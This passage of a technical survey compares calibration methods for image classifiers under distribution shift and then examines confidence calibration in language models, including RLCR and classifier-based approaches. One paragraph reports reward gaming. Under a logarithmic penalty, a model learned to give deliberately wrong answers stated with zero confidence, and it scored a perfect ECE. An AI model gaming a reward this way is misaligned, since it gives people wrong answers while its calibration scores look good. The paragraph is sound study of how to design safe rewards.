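| One temperature | 0.359 / 0.378 | 0.162 / 0.248 | 0.309 / 0.384 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.239 / 0.308 | 0.076 / 0.213 | 0.654 / 0.268 |
| New classification layers | 0.312 / 0.291 | 0.156 / 0.192 | 0.253 / 0.164 |

Neither approach always gives the lower ECE, even when both use the same form of correction. Fitting the calibrator after training gave the lower ECE in six of the nine pairs, including all three for temperature scaling. For matrix scaling, joint training prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100 but lost the whole benefit on CIFAR-10, where it did no better than the uncorrected ordinary network, which had an ECE of 0.207.

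Joint training lowered the temperature method's ECE from 0.189 to 0.111 on ordinary CIFAR-100 images but raised it from 0.309 to 0.384 on corrupted ones. The results on ordinary images alone would therefore have suggested using joint training.

The pairs differ in more than the timing of calibration, because the jointly trained networks also used different learning rates and were less accurate on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, the version with a slower final layer was nearly as accurate as the ordinary network on uncorrupted images (89.9% against 90.5%) but 5.5 points less accurate on corrupted ones (68.8% against 74.3%). On CIFAR-100, it was 5.4 points more accurate on uncorrupted images but 1.8 points less accurate on corrupted ones.

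### From unshifted to shifted rankings

Given these reversals, a ranking on unshifted images may not predict the ranking under shift. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when the order is identical and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Between the unshifted and shifted rankings, calculated from the average ranks of the twelve entries, tau is 0.28 on SVHN, 0.63 on CIFAR-10 and 0.38 on CIFAR-100.

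Matrix scaling ranked almost the same under shift as on unshifted images. Its average ranks on unshifted images were 2.0, 1.0 and 12.0, so a test on unshifted data would have shown that it was a poor choice for CIFAR-100. Label smoothing's average rank improved under shift from 7.3 to 4.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.3 to 1.0 on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 6.3 on SVHN. Two-stage variational training improved from 9.3 to 5.0 on SVHN and from 8.3 to 4.3 on CIFAR-100. The slower final layer got worse under shift, going from first place on CIFAR-100, with an average rank of 1.3, to 4.0, and from 2.7 to 6.0 on SVHN.

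Rankings by ECE alone were more stable on CIFAR-100, where Kendall's tau between the rankings on unshifted and corrupted images was about 0.75. Much of that agreement comes from methods that were very poorly calibrated on both kinds of image, such as matrix scaling and the ordinary network.

On SVHN, by contrast, ECE on unshifted images could be a poor guide to ECE on shifted ones. The network trained with both label smoothing and a slower final layer had the highest ECE of the twelve on unshifted digits, 0.075 compared with 0.033 for the ordinary network. On rotated digits, it had the third lowest, 0.249 compared with 0.438 for the ordinary network.

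*Beyond Accuracy* also tests whether rankings hold under shift, using satellite images, but it ranks 16 pretrained image networks rather than calibration methods. Under moderate synthetic cloud (level three of five), the ranking by ECE was almost unrelated to the ranking on clear images, with a Kendall's tau of 0.07. The ranking by accuracy was more stable, with a tau of 0.39. These figures are imprecise because there are only 16 networks, but agreement between rankings also fell as sensor noise and motion blur became more severe.

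The best-calibrated network also depended on the kind of damage. Under that level of cloud, it was a small Swin Transformer, with an ECE of 0.09. The same network had the same ECE under motion blur of that level, but ranked only near the middle of the networks tested, well behind a large Vision Transformer at 0.04.

Rankings on shifted data did agree with each other when the type of damage was the same. Kendall's tau between the ECE rankings under moderate cloud and under the heaviest cloud was 0.72. A few labelled images with light or moderate cloud may therefore be a better guide to performance under heavy cloud than a large set of clear images.

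### What repeats on another network

Kalampalikis and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with a Wide ResNet, which has fewer layers than a ResNet-101 but more channels in each. The table shows which entry had the best average rank.

| Network and images | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, unshifted | Jointly trained matrix scaling | Matrix scaling | Slower final layer |
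| ResNet-101, shifted | Matrix scaling | Matrix scaling | Label smoothing |
| Wide ResNet, unshifted | Jointly trained matrix scaling | Two-stage training (plain and variational tied) | Label smoothing |
| Wide ResNet, shifted | Slower final layer with label smoothing | Two-stage variational training | Label smoothing |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing again came first on every measure in the ranking, and matrix scaling again came last, with an ECE of 0.645. Matrix scaling also narrowly lost both of its first places, coming second on SVHN and tying for second with plain two-stage training on CIFAR-10.

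Most of the direct comparisons with label smoothing came out the same way as well:

| ECE under shift, Wide ResNet | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 0.343 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.397 | 0.165 | 0.294 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.281 | 0.098 | 0.645 |
| Slower final layer with label smoothing | 0.230 | 0.100 | 0.128 |

Label smoothing again had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on every dataset, and a higher ECE than matrix scaling on SVHN and CIFAR-10. On SVHN, label smoothing had a Brier score of 0.87 and temperature scaling 0.91, whereas the two had been about level on the ResNet-101. On CIFAR-10 they were still level, at 0.41.

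Combining label smoothing with a slower final layer gave the lowest ECE on rotated SVHN digits, but again the highest on unshifted ones. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the combination had an ECE of 0.259 with the ResNet-101, twice the 0.128 it had with the Wide ResNet, so its success there evidently depends on the network as well as the dataset.

Two-stage variational training ranked lower on ECE than before: second on SVHN, at 0.274, and fourth on CIFAR-100, at 0.156. It was again less accurate than the ordinary network under shift, by 3.3 points on SVHN and 4.9 points on CIFAR-100.

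Jordahn and Olmos tested the same Wide ResNet design under the same kinds of shift in 2024. Their results for the ordinary network nearly match those of the 2026 study, with an ECE under shift of 0.471 on SVHN in both and of 0.405 and 0.409 on CIFAR-100. The results for temperature scaling are also close. But the ranking of the two forms of two-stage training reversed on SVHN. The plain form had the lower ECE in 2024, at 0.310 against 0.357 for the variational form, but the higher in 2026, at 0.348 against 0.274. This happened even though Olmos worked on both studies and the 2026 experiments used the default settings from 2024. A ranking between two versions of one method can therefore fail to repeat even on the same kind of network and shift.

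## Why the best method changes from dataset to dataset

Matrix scaling came last on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, but it had already failed on uncorrupted ones, so the corruption can't have caused the failure. In other cases, the best method changes only after the shift, and some of these changes may come from how researchers score the methods.

### Corrections that fail before the shift

Kalampalikis and colleagues fitted matrix scaling on the images they had held back from training, which gave the correction far less data per fitted number on CIFAR-100 than elsewhere:

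| Dataset | Classes | Fitted numbers | Calibration images | Images per fitted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 110 | about 14,650 | 133 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 110 | 10,000 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,100 | 2,500 | 0.25 |

The correction has four fitted parameters for every calibration image, so it can probably classify nearly all of those images correctly. Once it does, the NLL keeps falling as the weights grow, so the fit has no natural stopping point and confidence rises towards 1. The results on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images are consistent with this. Accuracy was 46% and ECE was 0.50, which implies an average confidence of about 0.97 if the model was overconfident throughout. The NLL was 19.1, so if the errors produced nearly all of it, the model typically gave the true class a probability of around $10^{-15}$ when it was wrong. Kalampalikis and colleagues also report that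 the optimisation did not converge.

Corruption raised the ECE of matrix scaling from 0.50 to 0.65 and that of the ordinary network from 0.27 to 0.42, an increase of 0.15 in each case.

The experiment therefore shows that the failure came before the shift. A shortage of data probably caused it, but CIFAR-100 had both ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a quarter as many calibration images, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated. A matrix of the same size did much better when Kalampalikis and colleagues trained it jointly with the network on the other 47,500 images, reaching 67.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.11. However, the matrix's low learning rate may have helped as much as the extra data.

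Temperature scaling may have had the opposite problem, a fit that stopped short of the best temperature. It left an ECE of 0.189 on ordinary CIFAR-100 images, where Guo and colleagues had reached 0.013 with another network. Overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the method fitted only one number to 2,500 images. Corruption added another 0.12, raising the ECE to 0.309. If a better temperature had removed the initial error and corruption had still added 0.12, temperature scaling would have finished close to label smoothing's ECE of 0.112. Much of label smoothing's lead on CIFAR-100 could then be due to the poor temperature fit.

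### The direction of the error before the shift

Let $g$ be a model's average confidence minus its accuracy, so that a positive $g$ means overconfidence. With $\bar c$ for average confidence, $a$ for accuracy, and $s$ and $t$ for source and target,

$$g_t=g_s+(\bar c_t-\bar c_s)-(a_t-a_s).$$

A model's calibration gap after a shift, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, equals its gap on the source data plus the change in confidence minus the change in accuracy. This separates the error the model starts with from its response to the shift. If a network is calibrated on the source and meets the expectation consistency condition, confidence and accuracy change by the same amount and the gap stays at zero. Usually confidence falls less than accuracy, so the gap increases.

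Suppose a mild shift lowers accuracy by 0.04 and confidence by 0.02, and a severe one lowers them by 0.15 and 0.07. Confidence minus accuracy then rises by 0.02 under the mild shift and by 0.08 under the severe one.

| Gap on the source | After the mild shift | After the severe shift |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| +0.08 | +0.10 | +0.16 |

The calibrated model has the lowest calibration error under the mild shift and the underconfident one has the lowest under the severe shift, although all three models respond identically to each shift. A model that starts out underconfident by $u$ has lower calibration error than a calibrated one once the shift adds more than $u/2$ of overconfidence. This is why the underconfidence of many current networks can look like robustness.

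The formula can be applied to the rotated house numbers in the experiments by Kalampalikis and colleagues. They report ECE, which doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the errors on the rotated digits are so large that they must be mostly overconfidence. On ordinary digits, all three networks below were right about 96% of the time, so they couldn't be overconfident by more than about 0.04 on average. The two smoothed networks had ECEs of 0.071 and 0.075, so at least part of their error was underconfidence. The table treats all of their error on ordinary digits as underconfidence.

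| Network | Gap on the source | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Gap on rotated digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +0.033 | −0.082 | −0.488 | +0.438 |
| Label smoothing | −0.071 | −0.081 | −0.498 | +0.346 |
| Label smoothing, slower final layer | −0.075 | −0.178 | −0.502 | +0.249 |

On these figures, label smoothing's whole advantage over the ordinary network comes from its confidence before the digits were rotated. Rotation lowered confidence by 0.08 in both networks, so label smoothing did not make the network more sensitive to the shift. With the slower final layer, confidence fell by more than twice as much.

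The direction of the initial calibration error doesn't explain why matrix scaling succeeded on the same digits. Matrix scaling had an ECE of only 0.007 on ordinary digits, but its average confidence fell by about 0.25 under rotation, three times as much as the ordinary network's. Perhaps the pattern of all ten logits reveals an unusual digit when the largest logit alone doesn't. Another possible reason is that the same change in the logits moves a confidence of 0.96 more than one of 0.99, because the softmax flattens out near 1. Average confidence and accuracy aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

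### Size and kind of shift

Under the formula, the size of the shift matters within a dataset because a larger fall in accuracy favours models that start out underconfident. The size of the shift explains less of the difference between datasets. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C use the same kinds of corruption at the same severities, and the ordinary network lost similar amounts of accuracy on them (16 and 19 points). Matrix scaling still came first on CIFAR-10 and last on CIFAR-100, so neither the kind of corruption nor the size of the accuracy loss can explain the reversal.

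The five datasets on which Roschewitz and colleagues found that outliers worsened calibration on familiar images don't share a single type of natural shift either. The scanner changes in two of them, CXR and RETINA, but also in EMBED, one of the three datasets outside this group. Label frequencies change in CXR and RETINA too, but also in the other two, iCam and DomainNet. The number of classes doesn't separate the groups, because the five have at most 30 classes and EMBED has only four, though iCam has 182 and DomainNet 345. The eight datasets differ in so many ways that comparing them can't test any of the many explanations they suggest.

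The same difficulty arises in explaining why Karandikar and colleagues, who tested corrupted photographs, disagree with Roschewitz and colleagues, who tested natural shifts. The two studies also used different training losses and networks, and only Roschewitz and colleagues recalibrated every network they tested under shift. Whether the shift was natural could explain the disagreement, but this hasn't been shown.

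### Architecture and pretraining

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image models on ImageNet and its shifted versions. The models came from 16 families, each a design in several sizes, such as ViT or BiT. Before recalibration, several families overlapped when plotted by accuracy and ECE. After temperature scaling they separated, because differences in average confidence no longer hid other differences in calibration. At a given accuracy, ViT was better calibrated than BiT, and BiT was better calibrated than SimCLR, a ResNet trained first on unlabelled images and then on labelled ones.

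Neither the amount of pretraining data nor model size explained the order. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For a small version, ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. For a larger one it was 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236, with no steady trend. Within a family, larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images but better calibrated under heavy corruption.

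"Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" concludes that architecture is a major determinant of calibration, mostly by ruling out other explanations. But in its results, SimCLR and BiT differ in calibration even though both are ResNets, which suggests that the kind of pretraining matters even if the amount doesn't.

This is compatible with the advantage pretrained networks had in tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, who compared pretraining with none on shifted images. Minderer and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining and used ordinary ImageNet images. Pretraining may still have little effect on which calibration method works best, since Roschewitz and colleagues' main conclusions about losses and corrections were the same with or without it.

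Architecture can change which method is best, at least among methods that perform similarly. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced the ResNet-101 with a Wide ResNet and kept the data, shift and scoring the same, the best method changed in two of the three comparisons under shift.

### Rankings that change without any shift

*A Benchmark Study on Calibration* gives the best evidence that changing the dataset alone can change how models rank. It compares the ECE rankings of 6,466 networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection of small convolutional networks. The 6,466 networks differ in their connections, and each was trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes.

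The ranking of networks by calibration on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with the ranking on CIFAR-100 and none with the ranking on ImageNet. Among the thousand most accurate networks, the correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was negative. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet agreed somewhat better. Results for eleven transformers were similar. The same design change can also have different effects on different datasets. Widening the layers raised ECE from about 0.03 to 0.08 on ImageNet but changed it only modestly on CIFAR-10.

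These rankings compare architectures that were all trained the same way, so rankings of calibration methods may behave differently. They still mean that a change in the best method between two datasets is weak evidence about shift unless the ranking on ordinary images stayed the same.

Minderer and colleagues found much more stable rankings. Models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet kept that position on ImageNet-V2, on artistic renditions and on photographs chosen to be difficult. They kept the classes fixed and changed only the images, whereas the NATS-Bench networks learned a new task each time. They also compared very different designs, while NATS-Bench has thousands of close variants, which are easier to reorder because the differences between them are small.

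The next generation of networks didn't show this stability. Some were worse calibrated than older networks on ordinary photographs but better calibrated under shift.

### Regularisation strength

Kalampalikis and colleagues and Roschewitz and colleagues each used a single strength of label smoothing on all their datasets. But Kalampalikis and colleagues tuned the learning rates of their jointly trained networks separately for each dataset and architecture.

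The same label smoothing strength can make a network underconfident on one dataset and overconfident on another. With ten classes and a strength of 0.1, a network that meets its training targets has a confidence of 0.91 on training images. If it has the same confidence on new images, it is underconfident by 0.05 when it is right 96% of the time, as on SVHN, and overconfident by 0.01 when it is right 90% of the time, as on CIFAR-10. Real confidences vary from image to image, but this effect may explain some of why the best method changes from dataset to dataset.

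The best strength depends on which data is used for tuning. Take the network that is right 96% of the time, and suppose its confidence always equals its target, $1-0.9\varepsilon$. It is calibrated on the source when the strength $\varepsilon$ is 0.044. If a shift will add 0.20 to its gap, its confidence on the source should be 0.20 below its accuracy, which takes a strength of 0.27. Someone who tunes on source images would therefore choose 0.044 and lose most of the protection against the shift. Tuning on the target would give 0.27, but someone with those labels could use them to fit a temperature instead.

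Regularisation strength is a plausible reason the best method changes from dataset to dataset, but the published comparisons did not test it. Both groups held the strength of smoothing constant, so their results don't show how many winners would change with better tuning.

### How scoring affects the winner

ECE has two opposing biases. Wide bins make it too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. When bins contain few predictions, ECE is too high, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance and every deviation counts as miscalibration. Minderer and colleagues show that this second bias depends on the model's accuracy. In a perfectly calibrated bin of 25 predictions, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.10 if the true accuracy is 0.5, but only 0.04 if it is 0.95. Chance therefore raises ECE more for less accurate models. After temperature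 scaling, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate BiT networks appeared better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones.

This affects recalibrated models most, because they have little real error left to outweigh the noise. In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, ECE after temperature scaling roughly doubled with 100 bins and rose fivefold with 500, and the rankings at those two settings had almost nothing in common. ECE before temperature scaling was much steadier.

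Binning probably doesn't explain the reversals under shift. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, Kalampalikis and colleagues report an ECE of 0.309 for temperature scaling with either 10 or 500 bins, while the ECE for label smoothing rises only from 0.111 to 0.112. When a model is overconfident at every level, the gaps between confidence and accuracy all have the same sign, so their weighted sum is the same for any choice of bins. On uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images, where calibration errors are smaller, the same increase in bins raises the ECE for label smoothing from 0.041 to 0.079.

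A model that gives every image the same confidence can have a near-perfect ECE on real images too. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) took a ViT trained on ImageNet and replaced its confidence on every image with its accuracy on 10,000 calibration images. They split the remaining probability equally among the other classes and tested the result on 40,000 new images.

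| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The constant confidence has by far the lowest ECE and leaves accuracy unchanged, so it would rank first in a paper that reported only those two metrics, despite its poor Brier score and NLL. Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a proper score such as NLL alongside a matching measure of calibration error. They also note that several influential calibration papers report only accuracy and ECE or similar measures.

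AUROC on unrelated or noisy images, the test in which focal loss did well, is not a reliable substitute for ECE. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* finds that the two correlate among the most accurate CIFAR-10 networks but not across networks whose accuracy varies widely.

Average ranks discard the size of the differences between methods. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling, label smoothing and the one-sample version of two-stage variational training tied with an average rank of 4.0, but their ECEs were 0.162, 0.114 and 0.111.

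Higher accuracy also improves these ranks, which may be appropriate when the purpose is to choose a model. Minderer and colleagues compared two BiT networks that could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One network's error rate was 0.08 lower than the other's, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty as long as it declined no more than 70% of cases.

Averaging over corruptions can also determine which method ranks best. Suppose one method has an ECE of 0.02 at four severities and 0.42 at the fifth, the most severe, while another has 0.11 at all five. The first has the lower average ECE (0.10 versus 0.11) but would be a poor choice for a camera that often produces badly damaged images.

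Variation between runs matters mainly when results are close, as they are for label smoothing and two-stage variational training on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. On the same images, label smoothing's ECE is lower than temperature scaling's by more than eight times the standard error of label smoothing's mean over five runs, so chance is very unlikely to explain that gap.

Finally, many papers compare raw probabilities from networks whose logits have different scales, a practice Ashukha and colleagues warned against. A training method can then win on one dataset because its usual confidence happens to match the accuracy there, and lose on the next because it doesn't match.

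### An experiment to separate the causes

Roschewitz and colleagues already tested combinations of losses, corrections, architectures and datasets, so their design is a good base for further experiments. Researchers could corrupt each dataset's ordinary test images until accuracy fell as far as it does under the natural shift, to vary the kind of shift while holding its size constant. They could also score every network uncorrected, with a temperature fitted on source images, and with a temperature fitted on labelled target images using Ashukha and colleagues' split-half procedure. They should report average confidence and accuracy separately to show which way each model errs.

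Researchers could use CIFAR-100 to test the effect of the parameter count, because each image has one of 100 fine labels and one of 20 coarse labels. On the same images, matrix scaling needs 10,100 parameters for the fine labels and 420 for the coarse ones. If they kept 10,000 images out of training, researchers could fit the correction on 2,500, 5,000 or all of them without retraining the network.

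| Candidate cause | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little calibration data | Calibration images, or fine and coarse labels | Matrix scaling recovers on ordinary and corrupted images alike |
| Starting direction | The temperature | Leads in raw probabilities disappear with a temperature fitted on the target |
| Better separation of easy and hard inputs | The training loss | A lead in Brier score remains with that temperature, at equal accuracy |
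| Kind of shift | Natural or synthetic, with equal loss of accuracy | The ranking changes between the two |
| Architecture | The network, with data and shift fixed | The ranking changes in the same way in every run |
| Regularisation strength | The amount of smoothing | The best strength differs between datasets and explains the changes of winner |
| Scoring | ECE, Brier score and NLL, with several numbers of bins | The winner changes although the predictions are the same |

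Testing five training settings (cross-entropy, three strengths of label smoothing, and smoothing with entropy regularisation) on two architectures and eight datasets, with five random seeds each, would mean training 400 networks, close to the 420 that Roschewitz and colleagues trained. Adding the coarse labels of CIFAR-100 would require a few more, and the post-hoc corrections take very little compute to fit.

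## The same comparison in language models

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained language models on mathematics problems and tested their confidence on five sets of factual questions. One model learned to state its confidence during training. The other had ordinary training, and its confidence came from a small classifier fitted afterwards. The classifier had the lower ECE on all five sets. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced the first model's training method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and it beat classifiers on average in their tests.

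### What confidence means for a written answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. These probabilities apply to particular wordings, so "Paris" and "the French capital" split the probability of a single answer. A model that reasons in writing has also usually reached its answer before it writes the final version, so it gives the final answer's tokens probabilities close to 1. In one test by Damani and colleagues, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.36.

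One can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or train a separate predictor of whether the answer is right. The predictor can be a probe, a small model that takes the language model's internal activations as input, or a second language model that is given the question and the answer. Because an answer is either right or wrong, the Brier score here runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2.

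Temperature scaling can also correct stated confidence, but it can't move a confidence from above 50% to below 50%. If a model always states 90% and is right 20% of the time, even an enormous temperature leaves it overconfident by 0.30. This probably explains why, in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), temperature scaling lowered a small Llama model's ECE on obscure factual questions only from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling, which adds an offset, lowered it to 0.008. Both corrections were fitted and tested on the same kind of question. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the best temperature on medical exam questions was about 48, which compressed stated confidences between 50% and 100% into the range from 50% to 62%.

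### A reward for honest confidence

Early work used imitation to train models to state their confidence. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic problems, using its measured accuracy as the target for its stated confidence. The model stayed moderately calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that about a thousand graded answers were enough to train confidence estimates that generalised well.

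Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

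$$p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2.$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence $c$ is $2(p-c)$, so the expected reward is highest when the model states $p$, its probability of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. When the model states $p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also gets more reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

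A logarithmic penalty lacks this last property. With a 20% chance of being right, an honest model would earn −0.30 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0. In a toy guessing game, Damani and colleagues' model learned to give such answers, ending up with zero accuracy and a perfect ECE. The same penalty did not cause this collapse on real questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that the Brier penalty is safe only up to a weight of 1, and they observed this kind of gaming on practical datasets under unsafe rewards. They also designed safe rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which would be useful if accuracy is likely to fall.

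### Results on six unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The classifiers in the comparison were also copies of Qwen2.5-7B, trained to judge the ordinary model's answers.

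| Method | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, ECE | Unfamiliar tasks, accuracy | Unfamiliar tasks, ECE | Unfamiliar tasks, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

This classifier was trained with cross-entropy. RLCR's average lead over it in ECE was small, but results varied enough across datasets that the average is a poor guide to any one task. A second classifier differed only in using squared error as its loss.

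| ECE on unfamiliar tasks | RLCR accuracy | Before training | Ordinary | Classifier, cross-entropy | Classifier, squared error | Linear probe | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 61% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.30 |
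| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 45% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

Every column except ordinary reinforcement learning has the lowest ECE, or ties for it, on at least one task. RLCR has the lowest ECE without a tie only on TriviaQA. Its average ECE is lower than the cross-entropy classifier's, but without SimpleQA the classifier would average 0.16 and RLCR 0.18.

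Much of this happens because confidence varies less than accuracy across tasks, as in the image experiments. On CommonsenseQA, RLCR was right 91% of the time, so its average confidence can't have been more than 0.09 too high, and its ECE of 0.30 must be mostly underconfidence. On SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time, the error must be mostly overconfidence. The squared-error classifier seems to have given low confidence to almost everything unfamiliar, which made it well calibrated on SimpleQA but very poorly calibrated on GSM8K. Damani and colleagues likewise note that ordinary training produced uniformly high confidence, which happened to match the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

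The evidence for RLCR is stronger on ranking. Its AUROC, here the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, was higher than the cross-entropy classifier's on all six tasks, averaging 0.68 against 0.58. The penalties used for image networks did not consistently improve ranking. One possible reason for the difference is that RLCR's penalty, unlike label smoothing, applies to a separate output, the model's stated confidence, and rewards the model for lowering it specifically on answers it gets wrong.

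The RLCR prompt also required the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Without the analysis, its ECE on unfamiliar tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and the two classifiers all had an ECE of 0.10 on familiar problems. On five unfamiliar tasks, RLCR had an ECE of 0.25, the squared-error classifier 0.27 and the cross-entropy classifier 0.33. The order of the two classifiers therefore reversed when the training task changed. A short supervised stage before RLCR lowered its ECE to 0.18, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model had often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then written an arbitrary number instead. Adding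 one line to the prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Newer tests with the opposite result

Ni and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and a four-layer network that reads its final activations as the classifier. On familiar mathematics RLCR had a slightly lower ECE than the classifier, 0.105 against 0.120. The factual questions reversed the order:

| Factual questions | Accuracy, ordinary model | RLCR, ECE | Classifier, ECE | RLCR, AUROC | Classifier, AUROC |
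|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 31.7% | 0.284 | 0.143 | 0.741 | 0.668 |
| WebQuestions | 57.1% | 0.345 | 0.237 | 0.601 | 0.629 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 34.2% | 0.354 | 0.155 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| MuSiQue | 11.3% | 0.289 | 0.127 | 0.649 | 0.662 |
| PopQA | 21.5% | 0.497 | 0.218 | 0.662 | 0.654 |

The classifier had lower ECE than RLCR on every test set but did not rank answers better, so its advantage came from lower confidence. Its confidence averaged 0.35 and RLCR's 0.62, while both models were right about 31% of the time. The way Ni and colleagues trained this version of the classifier favours low confidence. The target is 0 for a wrong answer and the model's success rate on that question for a right one, so a question the model solves 70% of the time has an average target of only 0.49. All five test sets were also harder for the model than the mathematics, where it was right 64% of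 the time. An easy test such as CommonsenseQA might have favoured RLCR. Still, a second version of the classifier, trained on right-or-wrong labels, also clearly beat RLCR on the first three sets.

Their own method, CoCal, changes only the source of the classifier's examples. It uses answers the model gave throughout reinforcement learning, including early ones with more mistakes, instead of new answers from the finished model. With the same number of examples, average ECE on the factual questions fell from 0.176 to 0.104. CoCal runs alongside training but does not change the language model, so it is hard to assign to either family. As with outliers in the image experiments, a wider range of examples helped more than the choice of family.

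RLCR was also less accurate than ordinary training in these tests, scoring 53.9% against 63.8% on mathematics. The reward doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, however. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same model trained on the same collection of problems, where RLCR was slightly more accurate than ordinary training, at 65.3% against 64.2%.

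Researchers compared five methods that reward calibrated confidence on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight unfamiliar ones. Four of the methods train accuracy and confidence together, while the fifth, ReDoubt, trains confidence only after ordinary reinforcement learning has finished.

| Average ECE | Mathematics | Unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks, with a supervised stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
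| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 | 0.173 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.241 | 0.189 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.480 | 0.174 |

Kendall's tau between the first two columns is exactly 0, so the ranking on mathematics did not predict the ranking elsewhere. Training confidence afterwards, as ReDoubt does, worked better than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks. Damani and colleagues had tried a similar two-step version of their own method and found it worse than joint training, with an ECE of 0.25 against 0.21.

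The last column differs much less between methods. Before its supervised stage, the model almost always stated one of a few high numbers. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model produces, and Wang, Luo and colleagues show that the strength of the update towards or away from a number is proportional to how often the model states it. If the model states "20%" once in a thousand answers, the reward hardly changes how often it does so. This may be why average confidence was still above 0.9 after more than 400 steps in the RLCR-style runs in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), though those runs were only lightly tuned.

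The supervised stage fixes this by training on equal numbers of examples at every confidence level. Used alone, it lowered ECE on unfamiliar tasks from 0.469 to 0.255, but raised it from 0.034 to 0.306 on GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time. Outlier exposure had a similar drawback.
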